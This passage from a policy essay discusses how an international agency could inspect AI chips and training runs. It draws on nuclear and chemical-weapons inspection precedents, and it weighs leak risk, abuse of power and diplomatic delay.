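Teams would also need *mixed nationality*. In 1991 Brazil and Argentina, once nuclear rivals, created a joint agency that sends Argentines to inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians to inspect Argentine ones. Many of the inspectors work for national nuclear bodies and join the agency only for particular visits. Mixed teams make it harder to hide a finding. If three inspectors can each report alone, and each would independently hide a finding 30 per cent of the time, all three would hide it only 2.7 per cent of the time.

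With *common reporting*, every team would fill in the same form, listing the chips present, the operations used in each run, the earlier models each new one was derived from, and any access the host refused. The team would send the form to the agency and the host at the same time. Other members would receive the verdict but not the evidence, which would stay sealed. A company that wanted to keep a detail secret would have to persuade the agency, whereas today it can often redact the detail itself.

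Inspectors need protection from removal by governments. A state can usually refuse particular IAEA inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced ones assigned to it, about a third of the core group. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can object to an inspector when the OPCW proposes one, but can't remove an inspector from a team after receiving notice of the inspection. An AI agency could adopt this rule and give inspectors fixed terms. It should also employ them directly, because a government can recall an official it has only lent.

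Companies and governments could make these changes gradually. METR and the other evaluators could adopt a common form now. Governments could then license the evaluators under laws like the FRONTIER Act, and national institutes could recognise one another's licences and exchange observers. The United States and China would need a treaty only for the last step, when the observers became inspectors with a right of entry.

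The change would hamper safety work, because few engineers would talk to METR's evaluators as freely if those evaluators reported to foreign governments. Keeping two separate teams may be better. The United States already separates the two jobs in nuclear power. A national regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial plant to check safety, while the IAEA's job is to check for diversion of nuclear material. METR could continue to study whether models behave safely, while international inspectors counted chips and operations.

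### Power, leaks and delay

An agency that can approve training runs and disable chips would have great power over the world's economy, and whoever controlled it might use that power to favour their own companies or spy on opponents. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse parts of their treaty, but argue that without the treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument persuades only those who share their forecast. An agency that merely counted and reported would be much less dangerous and would be enough for a cap like the one between A and B.

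Leaks become more likely as the staff grows. If each inspector has a 2 per cent chance a year of passing on secrets, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is 11 per cent with six inspectors and 70 per cent with sixty. The agency can limit the damage by giving each inspector access to only a few sites and keeping code in facilities that the host also guards. The MIRI draft protects secrets less, because its technical body must pass everything it learns to both the US and Chinese governments, including information about each side's declared training runs. Those secrets would be worth less than today's, since monitored runs could use only approved methods, but the companies would still object.

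*The Open-Weight Paradox* names two more problems, the slow pace of diplomacy and the risk that industry captures the agency. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not agree on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. An opposition group revealed Iran's hidden enrichment plant in August 2002, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006. AI developers might release several generations of models in that time. The MIRI draft would therefore let the head of its technical body change thresholds immediately, but the changes would need the council's approval to last more than 30 days.

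Inspectors can move quickly when the major powers want them to. In September 2013 the United States and Russia agreed that Syria should give up its chemical weapons. The first inspectors arrived within three weeks, and by the following June Syria had shipped out the last of the 1,300 tonnes it had declared. But Syria had not declared everything, and later attacks showed that it had kept or rebuilt some of its capacity.
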